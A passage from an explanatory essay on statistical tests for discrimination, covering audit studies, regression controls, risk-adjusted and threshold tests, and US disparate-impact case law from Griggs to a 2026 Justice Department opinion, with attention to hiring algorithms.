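The gap reverses if the researcher uses better résumés, so that the average applicant is well above the pass mark. With a pass mark of −1, 84% of the less varied group pass, compared with 75% of the more varied group. The employer is now mainly avoiding unusually bad applicants, and the more varied group has more of those too. Heckman concludes that audits can find discrimination where there is none and hide it where it exists.

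In a written audit the employer never learns the hidden part of an invented applicant's quality. The argument then needs employers to guess at it, and their guesses to vary more for one group than for the other. Neumark (2012), in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies*, accepts that this is possible and offers a correction. His model of the chance of a callback is

Pr(callback) = Φ[(βx + γ − c) ÷ σ]

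Here *x* is the quality of the résumé, β is how much the employer values that quality, *c* is the pass mark and σ is the spread of the hidden part. Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below the number in brackets. The term γ represents discrimination, and is zero for white applicants and negative for Black applicants if employers mark them down. A researcher can't separate γ from σ when all the résumés are of the same quality, but can with two levels of quality, because a wider spread makes callbacks respond less to a better résumé.

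Suppose that the weaker résumé is one point below the pass mark and the stronger one is exactly at it, and that the spread is 1 for white applicants and 1.5 for Black applicants. The model then gives these callback rates:

| | Weaker résumé, white | Weaker résumé, Black | Stronger résumé, white | Stronger résumé, Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No discrimination | 16% | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| Employers take half a point off Black applicants | 16% | 16% | 50% | 37% |

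An audit that used only the weaker résumé would wrongly suggest a preference for Black applicants in the first row and equal treatment in the second.

A researcher with both résumés can find the penalty by working backwards from the second row. On the bell curve, callback rates of 16% and 50% for white applicants correspond to 1 and 0 standard deviations below the mark, so the better résumé is worth one standard deviation. For Black applicants, 16% and 37% correspond to 1 and 0.33, so the same improvement is worth 0.67. If employers value the improvement equally, the spread for Black applicants must be 1 ÷ 0.67, or 1.5, times as wide. One standard deviation for Black applicants is then 1.5 points, so the weaker résumé is 1.5 points below the mark for a Black applicant and one point below for a white applicant. The half-point difference is the penalty.

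Neumark applied this method to the Boston and Chicago data, which happened to include two levels of résumé quality. He estimated that the spread for Black applicants was 1.15 to 1.37 times as wide in his main analyses, though the difference could be due to chance. The correction increased the estimate of discrimination. Marking down Black applicants reduced their callback rate by an estimated 5 to 9 percentage points, while the wider spread raised it by 3 to 6. These figures are imprecise, with standard errors of about four points, but they do not support the idea that unequal spread created the original gap.

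The correction assumes that a better résumé is worth the same to an employer regardless of the applicant's race. If employers instead discount Black applicants' achievements, that would also explain why better résumés helped them so little, and the correction would count a form of discrimination as a wide spread. Neumark tested the assumption by checking whether qualifications all had weaker effects for Black applicants in the same proportion, as a wider spread would imply. The data were consistent with this pattern, but that doesn't rule out discounting by employers.

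Someone who only wants matched applicants to receive the same answer has less reason to worry about the objection. An employer who prefers one of two equivalent résumés because it expects one race to vary more is still using race. Neumark responds that, as far as he knows, legal writers don't regard assumptions about how much a group varies as discriminatory. He adds that the effect depends on the narrow range of résumés in an audit and may not carry over to real applicants. Either way, an audit needs weak, average and strong résumés, because equal treatment at one level doesn't show equal treatment at the others.

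### What a name conveys

Names may signal social class as well as race, so employers might be reacting to a belief that Lakisha comes from a poorer family than Emily. Bertrand and Mullainathan checked this by looking up the education of mothers who had given their children each name. If class explained the results, applicants with names chosen by more educated mothers should have received more callbacks, but the study found little relationship between the two. Kline and colleagues similarly found no clear evidence that employers responded differently to different names of the same race and sex.

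These checks compare Black names with one another, so they can't rule out that employers associate all of them with poverty. But an employer who assumes an applicant is probably poor because they are Black is drawing the kind of inference from race that the law forbids. The class objection succeeds only if the employer would react the same way to a white applicant whose name suggested a poor background.

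A more practical limitation is that the results may not apply to the many Black people who don't have distinctively Black names. Some employers will also overlook a name or not associate it with a race, in which case the audit understates how much race affects their decisions when they do know it.

The legal scholar and sociologist Issa Kohler-Hausmann made a more fundamental objection in 2019. An audit seems to assume that a person's race can be changed while everything else stays the same. On her account, race consists of how a society sorts people and what it attaches to the categories, such as where they live, which schools they attend and how others interpret their achievements. If a researcher holds all of this fixed, it is unclear what is left to change.

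Researchers can reply that printing a different name on an application changes what an employer believes about the applicant's race, not the race itself. Kline and colleagues describe their experiment as manipulating employers' perceptions. Such a manipulation is possible, and an employer's reaction to the name can cause an applicant to lose an interview.

This reply is enough to justify the experiment, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. An employer might also react to the font of a résumé, and nobody would call that racial discrimination. A reaction to the name is different because of the social meaning of race, which the researcher has to know before designing the study. Everyone agrees about that meaning in easy cases, but it is harder to decide how to treat membership of a Black professional association. If both résumés in a pair list it, a penalty for membership affects them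 equally and doesn't show up in the comparison. If only the Black applicant's résumé lists it, the same penalty counts as discrimination, though the employer may have been reacting to something other than race. Bertrand and Mullainathan chose names over affiliations for this reason.

Computer scientists face the same choice when they define counterfactual fairness, which requires that a decision stay the same when a person's group is changed and only the facts that don't depend on group are held fixed. Yashwant and colleagues say that this corresponds almost directly to a paired audit. But they differ when a woman would have had a different career as a man. Counterfactual fairness then requires comparing her with a man who had that other career, whereas the audit compares her with a man who had the same career as her.

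### Criteria that exclude a group

Holding everything else fixed also prevents an audit from detecting harm that comes through the fixed criteria. The Boston and Chicago employers called back applicants from wealthier neighbourhoods more often, and a good address helped Black and white applicants about equally. Suppose an employer calls back 15% of applicants from richer areas and 5% from poorer ones, whatever their names. If 70% of its white applicants and 30% of its Black applicants live in richer areas, it will call back 12% of the white applicants and 8% of the Black applicants, a ratio of 0.67. An audit using pairs of résumés with the same address would find no difference in treatment.

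An audit misses the effects of entry tests such as Dial's for the same reason. Some of the 108 large companies required personality tests or other assessments, and Kline and colleagues made sure that every invented applicant passed. This was a reasonable way to isolate the effect of the name, but the experiment could not have detected it if far more real Black applicants than white ones failed one of those assessments.

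Written audits also don't measure what happens after the invitation to interview. An employer might contact everyone fairly and then discriminate in the interview or the salary offer. Firms that handled callbacks centrally had smaller racial gaps, but Kline and colleagues warn that centralising them might only postpone discrimination to a later stage.

Supporters of equal treatment can accept all of this and say that exclusion by a neutral rule is a different wrong, which needs a different test. The law similarly separates disparate treatment from disparate impact. But a developer who adopts the paired audit as the whole definition of fairness treats neutral rules as fair whoever they exclude, even a rule that rejects everyone from poorer neighbourhoods.

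## The view that groups should be compared after accounting for legitimate factors

A rule that rejects everyone from poorer neighbourhoods passes a paired audit but may fail a comparison of selection rates, whatever the reason for the rule. Supporters of regression think the reason matters. Their standard is that people who are alike in relevant respects should fare alike, whatever their group. If an applicant's neighbourhood bears on how well they would do the job, a fair comparison is between people from similar neighbourhoods. If it doesn't, the employer can't use it to explain a gap in selection rates.

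### Why a raw gap proves little

An employer with vacancies in a warehouse and an office might hire half the people who apply to the warehouse and a tenth of those who apply to the office, regardless of sex. If 160 men and 40 women applied to the warehouse, and 40 men and 160 women to the office, it would hire 84 of the 200 men and 36 of the 200 women. The ratio of selection rates would be 0.43, almost as low as at Dial's sausage plant, even though each woman had the same chance as a man who applied for the same job.

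Raw rates can also hide discrimination, for example when an employer hires men and women at the same rate even though the women who apply are much better qualified.

Regression also covers decisions that nobody can easily audit with invented people, such as pay rises, police searches and prison sentences.

### What the group coefficient means

A regression estimates how a decision varies with several factors at once. For a yes-or-no decision, the usual version, which Grossman, Nyarko and Goel (2024) discuss in *Reconciling Legal and Empirical Conceptions of Disparate Impact*, looks like this:

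Pr(yes) = logit⁻¹(α + θG + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

G is 1 for members of one group and 0 for members of the other. The *x*s are the controls, such as experience or credit score, and each β is the estimated weight of that control in the decisions. The function logit⁻¹ converts any number into a probability. The group coefficient θ is the adjusted disparity.

Because of that conversion, θ describes odds, the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no. Among people with the same controls, e^θ is one group's odds divided by the other's. If θ is −0.405, this ratio is two-thirds, so a Black applicant has a 40% chance when a white applicant with the same record has a 50% chance, and about 86% when the white applicant has 90%. The model assumes this ratio is the same for everyone, so an analyst can't use it to detect a penalty that falls mainly on borderline applicants without adding terms for that.

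A negative θ means that a gap remains among people with the same recorded factors. To read that gap as discrimination, one must also assume that the analyst has controlled for everything that legitimately affects the decision and nothing else. Most disputes about regression evidence are about whether the analyst left out a legitimate factor or included one that isn't legitimate.

### How many factors a court requires

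The *Reference Guide on Multiple Regression*, written for US judges, lists race and sex discrimination cases among the most common uses of the method in court. Defendants in such cases can almost always name a factor that the plaintiff's expert left out. In *Bazemore v. Friday* (1986), the U.S. Supreme Court considered how much such an omission matters.

Until August 1965, the North Carolina Agricultural Extension Service, which taught farming and household skills, had a white branch and a "Negro branch" and paid its Black employees less. It then merged the branches, but some of the pay gap remained. An expert for the federal government measured the gap with regressions of this form:

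salary = a + b × (1 if Black) + c × education + d × tenure + e × job title

Here the group coefficient *b* is an amount in dollars. In 1974, Black employees earned $331 a year less than white employees with the same education, tenure and job title. In 1975 the gap was $395. Both gaps were statistically significant, but a smaller one in 1981 was not.

The appeal court rejected this evidence because a proper regression should include "all measurable variables thought to have an effect on salary level". The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that leaving out a factor normally "will affect the analysis' probativeness, not its admissibility". A court should therefore hear the evidence and decide how much it proves. Employees need only show that discrimination is more likely than not. The justices added that some regressions may be too incomplete to be relevant, but this one accounted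 for the major factors.

Other evidence in the case suggested that the missing factors would not have helped the employer. Some counties contributed less to salaries than others, but the government presented evidence that Black employees were not concentrated in those counties. Job performance was another missing factor. When the employer's own expert added performance rankings, the salary gap he found for 1975 grew from $384 to $475, although a fifth of the data was then missing.

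The Second Circuit, a federal appeal court, went further in *Sobel v. Yeshiva University* (1988), reading *Bazemore* as requiring a defendant to show that the missing factors would weaken the disparity. Placing this burden on the employer seems sensible, since the employer usually holds the records. But it also means that a plaintiff can win with an adjusted disparity that would have disappeared with better data, which neither side had.

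### Death sentences in Georgia

In 1978 a Georgia jury convicted Warren McCleskey, a Black man, of murdering a white police officer during a robbery, and the court sentenced him to death. He challenged the sentence with a study in which David Baldus and two other professors examined more than 2,000 Georgia murder cases from the 1970s.

| Defendant | Victim | Prosecutor sought death | Death sentence |
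|---|---|---|---|
| Black | white | 70% | 22% |
| white | white | 32% | 8% |
| white | Black | 19% | 3% |
| Black | Black | 15% | 1% |

Comparing defendants by race alone would have hidden this pattern. Overall, 4% of Black defendants and 7% of white defendants received death sentences. The figures imply that only about one in seven Black defendants were charged with killing a white person, so the 22% rate carried little weight in their average.

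Killings of white and Black victims might have differed in other ways, so Baldus took account of 230 nonracial factors that could have explained the disparities. In one model with 39 such factors, defendants charged with killing white people were 4.3 times as likely to receive a death sentence as those charged with killing Black people. Black defendants were 1.1 times as likely to receive one as other defendants. Baldus testified that race mattered most in moderately severe cases, where jurors had a real choice. Among those cases, 34.4% of those with white victims ended in a death sentence, compared with 14.4% of those with Black victims.

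The federal district court that heard this challenge found faults in the study. Some of the data were missing, and adding 20 more factors made the effect of race much less statistically significant. Even the largest model explained less than half of the variation in sentences. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), the Supreme Court assumed that the study was statistically valid but still ruled against McCleskey, by five votes to four.

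The majority held that McCleskey had to prove that the people who decided his own case acted with a discriminatory purpose. One of his experts had conceded that statistics about averages could not establish this. The majority also distinguished *Bazemore*, reasoning that an employer's decisions come from one organisation, which judges people by their fitness for a particular job and can explain its decisions in court. Georgia's death sentences came from hundreds of juries, which could weigh almost anything about a defendant, and courts do not ask juries to explain their decisions.

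More controls would not have saved McCleskey's claim. He lost with a study that accounted for 230 factors, after the Court had accepted a regression with three in *Bazemore*. The cases differed in what the statistics had to prove. In that respect, a company that scores every applicant with the same model is much closer to the employer in *Bazemore* than to Georgia's juries.

Scott Phillips and Justin Marceau later followed the cases in the Baldus study to their final outcomes. According to the Death Penalty Information Center's *35 Years After McCleskey v. Kemp*, they found in 2019 that Georgia had executed people convicted of killing white victims at about 17 times the rate for those convicted of killing Black victims.

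### Leaving a factor out and putting one in

Omitted-variable bias arises when the analyst leaves out a legitimate factor that differs between the groups. *Fast Threshold Tests for Detecting Discrimination* (2017) gives the example of police officers who search drivers partly for seeming evasive. If evasiveness does indicate contraband and is more common in one group, but the records don't mention it, a regression may suggest discrimination where there is none.

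In a simple linear regression, the size of the error is

bias = (effect of the missing factor on the decision) × (difference between the groups in that factor, among people with the same controls)

The bias matters only if both terms are substantial. If working in a generous county had added $1,000 to a salary in *Bazemore*, Black employees would have had to be 33 percentage points less likely than similar white employees to work in one for this to explain the whole $331 gap. The evidence that they were not concentrated in the less generous counties was therefore a good answer to the employer.

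An analyst who worries only about omitted factors will control for every variable available. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2019) call this a kitchen-sink regression in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*. It can cause the opposite error, included-variable bias, in which controlling for a factor that does not justify the decision hides part of the disparity.

The same researchers illustrate this with a simplified version of *Griggs*, the Duke Power case, in the supplement to *Measuring Disparate Impact in Human and Machine Decisions*. A company promotes only people with a high-school diploma, and among those it favours the more experienced. The two races have the same range of experience, but fewer Black employees have diplomas. With 400 employees of each race, the results might look like this:

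| | White employees | Black employees |
|---|---|---|
| With a diploma | 300 | 100 |
| Promoted | 150 | 50 |
| Promotion rate, everyone | 37.5% | 12.5% |
| Promotion rate, with a diploma | 50% | 50% |
| Promotion rate, without a diploma | 0% | 0% |

A regression that controls for experience gives an adjusted disparity of 25 percentage points. If the analyst also controls for the diploma, in a model that correctly describes how the company decides, the disparity falls to zero. But the diploma rule kept Black employees from promotion, and if diplomas have nothing to do with the work, controlling for them hides the kind of practice that the Supreme Court found unlawful in *Griggs*.

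Now suppose that the job involves reading technical manuals, and that people without a diploma usually can't do it. The table stays the same, but the first regression is now the misleading one, because it omits a legitimate factor. Telling the two situations apart requires evidence of whether the diploma predicts good work, which the promotion records don't contain.

Controls that look ordinary can hide discrimination. In *Bazemore*, the employees also complained that the Extension Service discriminated in promotions to county chairman. A pay regression that controls for job title compares chairmen with chairmen, so any salary that Black agents lost because the Service passed them over would not appear in the $331. Jung and colleagues make a similar point about redlining, the historical practice of refusing mortgages to people in minority neighbourhoods. A regression that controlled for the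 borrower's neighbourhood would show no discrimination, even though lenders were using the neighbourhood to discriminate.

Most factors are only partly justified. A borrower's postcode may help somewhat in predicting repayment but also be a strong predictor of race. The legal scholar Ian Ayres, who named the problem of included-variable bias, proposed keeping such controls but capping their weight at a level the decision-maker could justify. In practice, any particular cap is hard to defend.

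### Comparing people at equal risk

Jung and colleagues developed a method, risk-adjusted regression, for setting the weights from data. It suits decisions with a clear purpose, such as lending to people who will repay or frisking people who are carrying weapons.

An analyst first uses all the available information, including race, to estimate the chance of the relevant outcome for each person. For a frisk, this is the chance that officers would find a weapon. The next step is a regression with this estimated risk, μ, as the only control:

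Pr(frisk) = logit⁻¹(θG + g(μ))

The function *g* lets the frisk rate rise with risk in whatever pattern fits the data. A positive θ means officers frisk members of one group more often than equally risky members of the other. A detail such as a neighbourhood or a nervous gesture now matters only as far as it helps to predict weapons, so an irrelevant detail can't explain the gap away. Finally, the analyst checks whether facts missing from the records could overturn the result.

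The researchers applied this to 2.2 million pedestrian stops by New York police between 2008 and 2011. Officers frisked 44% of the white people they stopped, 57% of the Black people and 58% of the Hispanic people. The researchers estimated the risk model from frisks in 2008 and 2009, and used it to compare people stopped in 2010 and 2011.

| Controls | Black pedestrians' odds of a frisk, relative to white | Hispanic pedestrians' odds, relative to white |
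|---|---|---|
| None | about 1.7 | about 1.7 |
| All recorded factors | about 1.2 | about 1.2 |
| Estimated risk | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Estimated risk and location | 2.0 | 1.6 |

The kitchen-sink regression removes most of the raw disparity, partly because it controls for entries such as "furtive movements". Officers recorded these entries at different rates for different races, but the entries were poor predictors of a weapon. Comparing pedestrians at equal risk makes the disparity larger than it was with no controls. Among stopped pedestrians, officers frisked white people least, although an estimated 2.7% of them carried weapons, compared with 1.5% of Black and 1.7% of Hispanic people.

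To check both methods against a known answer, the researchers created artificial data in which officers ignored race but relied on the same poor predictors. At equal risk, Black pedestrians' odds of a frisk were 1.6 times those of white pedestrians. Risk-adjusted regression recovered this figure almost exactly, while the kitchen-sink regression showed roughly equal treatment. The kitchen-sink result was correct about disparate treatment but missed nearly all of the disparate impact.

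The main weakness is the estimate of risk. Police learn whether someone has a weapon only by frisking them, so the analyst has to assume that people whom officers didn't frisk were as risky as people with similar records whom they did. But an officer might have heard a suspicious answer and not recorded it on the form. In the final step, the researchers therefore tested the effect of an unrecorded fact that could up to triple both the odds of a frisk and the odds of finding a weapon. They let how common it was vary freely in each racial group and looked for the combination that reduced the disparity most. Even with that combination, Black and Hispanic pedestrians had higher odds of a frisk.

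The researchers set the limit at three because they had deleted 20 important entries from their artificial data, and an allowance of that size easily covered the resulting error.

The method also produces an average, which depends on who is included. Low-risk Hispanic pedestrians were more likely to be frisked than low-risk Black pedestrians, but at higher risks the order reversed. Which of the two groups fared worse overall therefore depends on how much weight the analyst gives each level of risk. Both fared worse than white pedestrians at every level, so this problem doesn't affect the main result.

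Grossman and colleagues studied about 1.5 million stops in California in 2022 and found similar disparities at equal risk for several large police agencies. They relate this evidence to the second step of a disparate-impact case, in which the decision-maker must justify the gap. For the third step, they simulated alternative policies of searching everyone above a fixed level of estimated risk. Under some of these policies, police would have found more contraband with fewer searches and smaller racial disparities.

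Risk adjustment is harder to apply to hiring than to weapon searches, because the presence of a weapon is a fact, while the quality of someone's work is often a supervisor's opinion. If prejudiced supervisors underrate women, an analyst who estimates quality from their ratings will underrate women too, and hiring fewer of them will wrongly appear justified.

### Judging decisions by how they turn out

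The economist Gary Becker proposed a test that does not require choosing controls. If a bank lends only to exceptionally reliable Black applicants but to ordinary white ones, its Black borrowers should repay more often. Becker's test, called an outcome test, compares success rates among the people selected. It can be run without knowing what the loan officer saw, and *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) describes it as one of the most popular empirical methods for detecting discrimination. In policing, success means finding contraband, so a lower hit rate for one group suggests that officers search its members on weaker evidence.

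The outcome test can go wrong even with perfect data. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) gives a hypothetical example in which officers search anyone with at least a 10% chance of carrying contraband. White drivers come in two easily distinguishable types, with a 1% or a 75% chance. Black drivers have either a 1% or a 50% chance. The officers search everyone except the 1% drivers, so 75% of their searches of white drivers succeed and 50% of their searches of Black drivers do. The outcome test suggests discrimination against Black drivers, although everyone faced the same 10% threshold.

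A double standard exists when the minimum evidence needed for a search differs between groups. The hit rate can fail to reveal this difference because it is an average over everyone searched, including people far above the threshold. This problem is called infra-marginality. Simoiu and colleagues constructed two scenarios with identical search and hit rates but opposite double standards.

| | Red drivers | Blue drivers |
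|---|---|---|
| Share searched, both scenarios | 71% | 64% |
| Searches that succeed, both scenarios | 39% | 44% |
| Threshold in the first scenario | 30% | 35% |
| Threshold in the second scenario | 30% | 25% |

In both scenarios officers search red drivers more often and with less success, so a raw comparison and an outcome test both suggest discrimination against them. That conclusion is correct in the first scenario but wrong in the second, where officers require less evidence to search blue drivers. Blue drivers still have a lower search rate because more of them are clearly innocent, and a higher hit rate because more of them are clearly guilty.

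This can easily happen in policing, where innocent people who expect the police to treat them badly may act nervously, which makes them harder to tell apart from the guilty. The problem also arises in medical testing. *Assessing racial inequality in COVID-19 testing with Bayesian threshold tests* (2020) considers whether a higher share of positive tests among Black patients means that they had to be sicker to get a test. Infection rates per person were much higher in Black populations, so the share of positive tests could have differed even if everyone faced the same standard.

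### Estimating the threshold directly

Simoiu and colleagues responded with the threshold test, which tries to estimate the standards themselves. Their model assumes that an officer judges each driver's chance of carrying contraband, *p*, and searches if *p* is at least *t*, the threshold for that race in that police department. The search succeeds with probability *p*. The analyst can't see *p* or *t*, but can estimate the thresholds and distributions of risk that best explain the recorded searches and hits. If *t* is lower for one race, officers are discriminating against that race.

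The two scenarios above show why this is difficult. For each group in each department, the analyst observes two numbers, the search rate and the hit rate, but has to estimate three: the average risk, its spread and the threshold. The researchers solve this by studying many departments together. They assume that the average and the spread each combine a race effect that is the same in every department with a department effect that is the same for every race. With three racial groups and 100 departments, this leaves 504 unknown quantities, 300 of them thresholds, to estimate from 600 observed rates.

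Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel applied the threshold test to 4.5 million traffic stops by the 100 largest police departments in North Carolina, and found that infra-marginality can make outcome tests misleading in practice as well as in theory. The threshold test improves on outcome tests, but Jung and colleagues point out that its results depend partly on assumptions about risk, and that using it properly takes considerable statistical skill.

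The threshold test also checks only whether officers used the same threshold for everyone. A bank that applied one threshold to every applicant's estimated risk would pass, even if it ignored information that would identify reliable borrowers in a minority group.

### Disadvantages already in the record

An employer may respond to a record that reflects somebody else's discrimination. *Systemic Discrimination* (2022), by the economists Aislinn Bohren, Peter Hull and Alex Imas, defines direct discrimination as treating people with the same record differently because of their group. Systemic discrimination occurs when equally qualified people fare differently because their records differ by group. Total discrimination is the sum of the two.

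In a hypothetical pool of applicants, everyone would do the job equally well. Because some former managers were prejudiced, 70% of the white applicants have a strong reference but only 40% of the Black applicants do. The employer calls back 80% of white applicants with a strong reference and 40% of those without one. For Black applicants, both rates are ten percentage points lower.

white: 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 40% = 68%

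Black: 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 30% = 46%

Of the 22-point gap among these equally able people, 10 points are direct discrimination and the other 12 are systemic, because they come from the references. A regression that controls for references will measure only the direct discrimination, as will a paired audit.

The employer could object that it sees only references and can't know who is equally able. Grossman and colleagues make a related objection to a measure that compares, across groups, how often judges release defendants who would behave the same way. Even a judge who uses the evidence as well as possible can fail this test, because the evidence is more revealing for one group than for the other. To pass, the judge might have to detain people who seem low-risk.

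This is a strong reason not to blame the employer for the 12 points, but it doesn't make them harmless. A school, a first employer and a second employer can each control for the record that the previous one produced. Each may report an adjusted disparity of zero, while equally able people end up with very different careers. Disparate-impact law requires employers to justify some practices whose effects they neither intended nor caused. Duke Power, for example, had to justify its job requirements even though it was not responsible for the schools its Black employees had attended.

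### Who decides what counts

Data can settle part of the argument over which factors to control for, such as how well references predict performance. But a factor can be predictive without being legitimate. Race itself helps to predict the outcome in some data, and US law still generally forbids police to search people, or employers to reject them, on that basis. The same question arises for less obvious factors, such as being able to work late at short notice. If employees who can do so really are more productive, and fewer women can because they do more of the childcare, a regression can estimate how much productivity the employer would lose by ignoring availability, but it can't settle whether the employer or the women should bear the loss.

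Risk-adjusted regression replaces a long list of such choices with a single choice of the outcome that the decision is supposed to serve. This is a considerable advantage because one choice is easier to see and debate, but someone still has to make it. In the New York study, the researchers took the purpose of a frisk to be finding weapons. A police commander might say that frisks also deter crime in dangerous areas, so the researchers repeated the analysis with controls for location. The disparity for Hispanic pedestrians fell from 1.9 to 1.6. If deterrence is a good reason to frisk low-risk people, the lower figure corrects an omission in the first analysis; otherwise, it understates the unjustified disparity.

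A developer who wants a hiring model to have no adjusted disparity therefore has to say which factors to adjust for, and why. In the promotion example, the company's decisions would fail a specification that adjusts for experience alone but pass one that also adjusts for the diploma.

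## What should follow from a failed test: a demand for justification, or only a suspicion of intent

Suppose the promotion company fails a test that adjusts for experience alone. Under the approach US courts have taken since *Griggs*, it must show how the diploma requirement relates to the work. The US Justice Department's current position is that the gap matters only if it suggests that the company meant to keep Black employees out. Neither side treats a disparity as proof of a violation. They disagree about what the employer has to explain and what employers will do beforehand to avoid explaining it.

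### A disparity as the start of an inquiry

In *Griggs*, the lower courts found that Duke Power did not intend to discriminate. The Supreme Court ruled against the company anyway, reasoning that Congress was concerned with the consequences of employment practices as well as the motives behind them. The Court objected to "artificial, arbitrary, and unnecessary barriers" rather than to unequal results as such, and an employer can keep a barrier that measures whether people can do the job.

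*Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988) extended this reasoning to decisions made without a formal test. Clara Watson, a Black bank teller, applied for four promotions, and the bank gave each one to a white candidate. It had no precise criteria and relied on its supervisors' judgement. The Supreme Court held that she could challenge this practice because of its effects, since an employer could otherwise escape *Griggs* by replacing an exam with an interview. The same logic covers software that ranks applicants in a way nobody can reduce to a list of criteria. But the justices didn't want a formula for judging effects, and Raghavan and Kim note that the Court observed that the four-fifths rule had been no more than a rule of thumb for judges.

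The Supreme Court held in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) that the absence of an overall disparity does not close the inquiry that a disparity would open. A state agency required candidates for promotion to supervisor to pass a written exam, then chose among those who passed based on past performance, supervisors' recommendations and seniority.

| | Black candidates | White candidates | Black rate divided by white rate |
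|---|---|---|---|
| Took the exam | 48 | 259 | |
| Passed | 26 (54%) | 206 (80%) | 0.68 |
| Won promotion | 11 (23%) | 35 (14%) | 1.70 |

The state argued that its final results, which favoured Black candidates, were a complete defence. The Court rejected this argument by five votes to four. It reasoned that Title VII protects individuals, so if the exam had nothing to do with the job, promoting 11 Black candidates did not help the 22 who had failed it. The dissenters replied that employers should be able to use group statistics to answer a claim based on them, and warned that employers with little money might turn to quotas. A developer who checks only the final selection rates of a hiring system is relying on the defence that the Court rejected.

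*Jones v. City of Boston* (2014) shows how small a disparity can start an inquiry. Over eight years of testing Boston police officers' hair for cocaine, about 1.3% of Black officers and cadets tested positive, compared with 0.3% of white ones. The ratio of pass rates was about 0.99, which easily satisfies the four-fifths rule, but a Black officer was more than four times as likely to fail, and chance could not plausibly explain the difference. A federal appeal court held that this was enough for a prima facie case, without holding that the police had discriminated. In 2016 the same court accepted that the test was job-related, but sent the case back because a jury could find that the department had refused a better alternative, a series of follow-up urine tests for officers whose hair tested positive. Had the judges used 0.80 as a definition of discrimination, they would not have considered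 whether the hair test was reliable enough to end someone's career.

### From judging a practice to designing one

Raghavan and Kim accept statistical tests as a way to establish a prima facie case of discrimination, but think the tests become hazardous when developers design models to pass them. A prima facie case is expensive even for an employer that eventually wins, so employers have a strong incentive to avoid one. If a firm rebuilds its model until it passes the test the firm expects a court to use, a plaintiff may find it difficult or impossible to establish a prima facie case.

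For decades, industrial psychologists have checked their tests for adverse impact before using them, but according to Raghavan and Kim, they usually weigh the result against evidence of validity and try to understand how the test works. An automatic search replaces this judgement with a trade-off that the developer fixes in advance. The developer may never learn why the groups scored differently, or what other models the search passed over. If the developer would have preferred a model that didn't rely heavily on where applicants went to school, but forgot to specify this, the search won't take it into account.

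Developers also know how the people in the training data turned out, which courts usually don't, so they can check for problems that selection rates can't reveal. Raghavan and Kim therefore accept testing before release, but they object to testing for so little at the one stage when much more is possible.

### A disparity as evidence of intent

The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, set out the opposing view on 9 June 2026 at the request of the EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) says that the Constitution requires governments to treat people equally but doesn't guarantee equal results, and that a government can't pressure private employers into discrimination it may not practise itself. The Office argues that if employers are liable for unequal results, they will protect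 themselves by making decisions because of race to control those results. Nearly every job requirement affects some group more than another, so nearly every employer feels this pressure.

The Office relies on two Supreme Court cases to show that the danger is real. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), most production-line workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery were nonwhite, while most workers in other jobs were white. An appeals court held that this contrast was enough for a prima facie case. The Supreme Court disagreed, because any employer with a racially imbalanced section of its workforce could then be sued, and for many the only practicable protection would be a quota. It required plaintiffs to identify the specific practice that caused the imbalance.

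*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) arose after New Haven, Connecticut, threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters. Minority candidates had passed at about half the rate of white candidates, and the city feared a disparate-impact suit. White and Hispanic firefighters who had done well sued the city for disparate treatment and won. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote in a separate opinion that disparate-impact law places "a racial thumb on the scales", and that the Court would one day have to decide whether the law was constitutional. He suggested that it might survive as an evidentiary tool to "smoke out" intentional discrimination. The Office has adopted this suggestion as its reading of Title VII.

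*Ricci* supports the Office less than it first appears to. The majority agreed that the exam's pass rates amounted to a prima facie case, but the city still lost because it lacked strong evidence that the exam was unrelated to the job or that it had refused an equally valid alternative. New Haven had treated the failed test as conclusive, while the Court saw it as only the start of an inquiry, a position that supporters of the *Griggs* approach can also take. The Office answers in a footnote that this makes its point stronger, since the city made a decision based on race even though it was not liable. That is fair, but courts could remedy the problem by narrowing the liability, or employers could get better advice about what the liability is.

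The Office also has to explain *Griggs*, where the Court imposed liability despite a finding of no intent. It points out that Duke Power had rigidly segregated its jobs and introduced its new test requirement on the day Title VII took effect, so there was at least a serious risk of intentional discrimination. This is persuasive as history, but the Court wrote that good intent would not redeem such practices, which is hard to read as a remark about hidden bad intent.

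### How much a gap says about motive

A disparity on its own is usually weak evidence of motive. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 employers chose their hiring test in order to exclude a group. Of those 50, 45 have a ratio below 0.80, but so do 380 of the other 950, because many ordinary tests affect groups differently. Only 45 of the 425 employers with a low ratio, or about 11%, therefore have the motive.

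Suppose all 425 are offered an alternative test that works equally well, costs no more and has a smaller gap. If 27 of the 45 with the motive refuse it, and 19 of the 380 without the motive also refuse, then about 59% of those who refuse (27 of 46) have the motive. The Office reasons in much the same way, since it wants courts to infer discrimination only after they have eliminated the innocent explanations.

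This calculation leaves out employers who had no bad motive but whose tests predict nothing. Some of the 380 may be in this group, and the *Griggs* approach exists largely to reach such employers. Hiring software could make these cases more common, because a firm can release a model that produces a large gap without anyone intending it or knowing about it. If liability depends on a likely motive, a court would have to ask about the motives of the people who built or bought the model, who may not have had any motive to discriminate.

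### Three corrections

The Office proposes three changes to how courts and agencies apply Title VII and considers all three necessary to keep the statute constitutional.

It would make business necessity easy to prove. An employer would need to show only that a practice is a reasonable way to serve a valid purpose, and courts would presume that common requirements are job-related. The Office lists aptitude tests, background checks and high-school graduation among these requirements, so Duke Power would have begun with a presumption in its favour. Dial might also have kept its strength test, because a lifting test, even one harder than the job, is not an irrational way to choose workers for a job that involves lifting.

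Plaintiffs would also have to show that a particular practice caused the gap, rather than some outside factor or another of the employer's practices. They would need to allege specific facts about this before the employer has to hand over any records.

Finally, they would have to prove that an alternative would cause a smaller disparity and serve the employer equally well, taking cost into account. If the alternative's cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable, the employer wins. The Office reasons that a business that declined a more expensive option probably did so because of the expense. In *Jones*, the city might have won by arguing that extra urine tests cost money.

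### The reply, and the words of the statute

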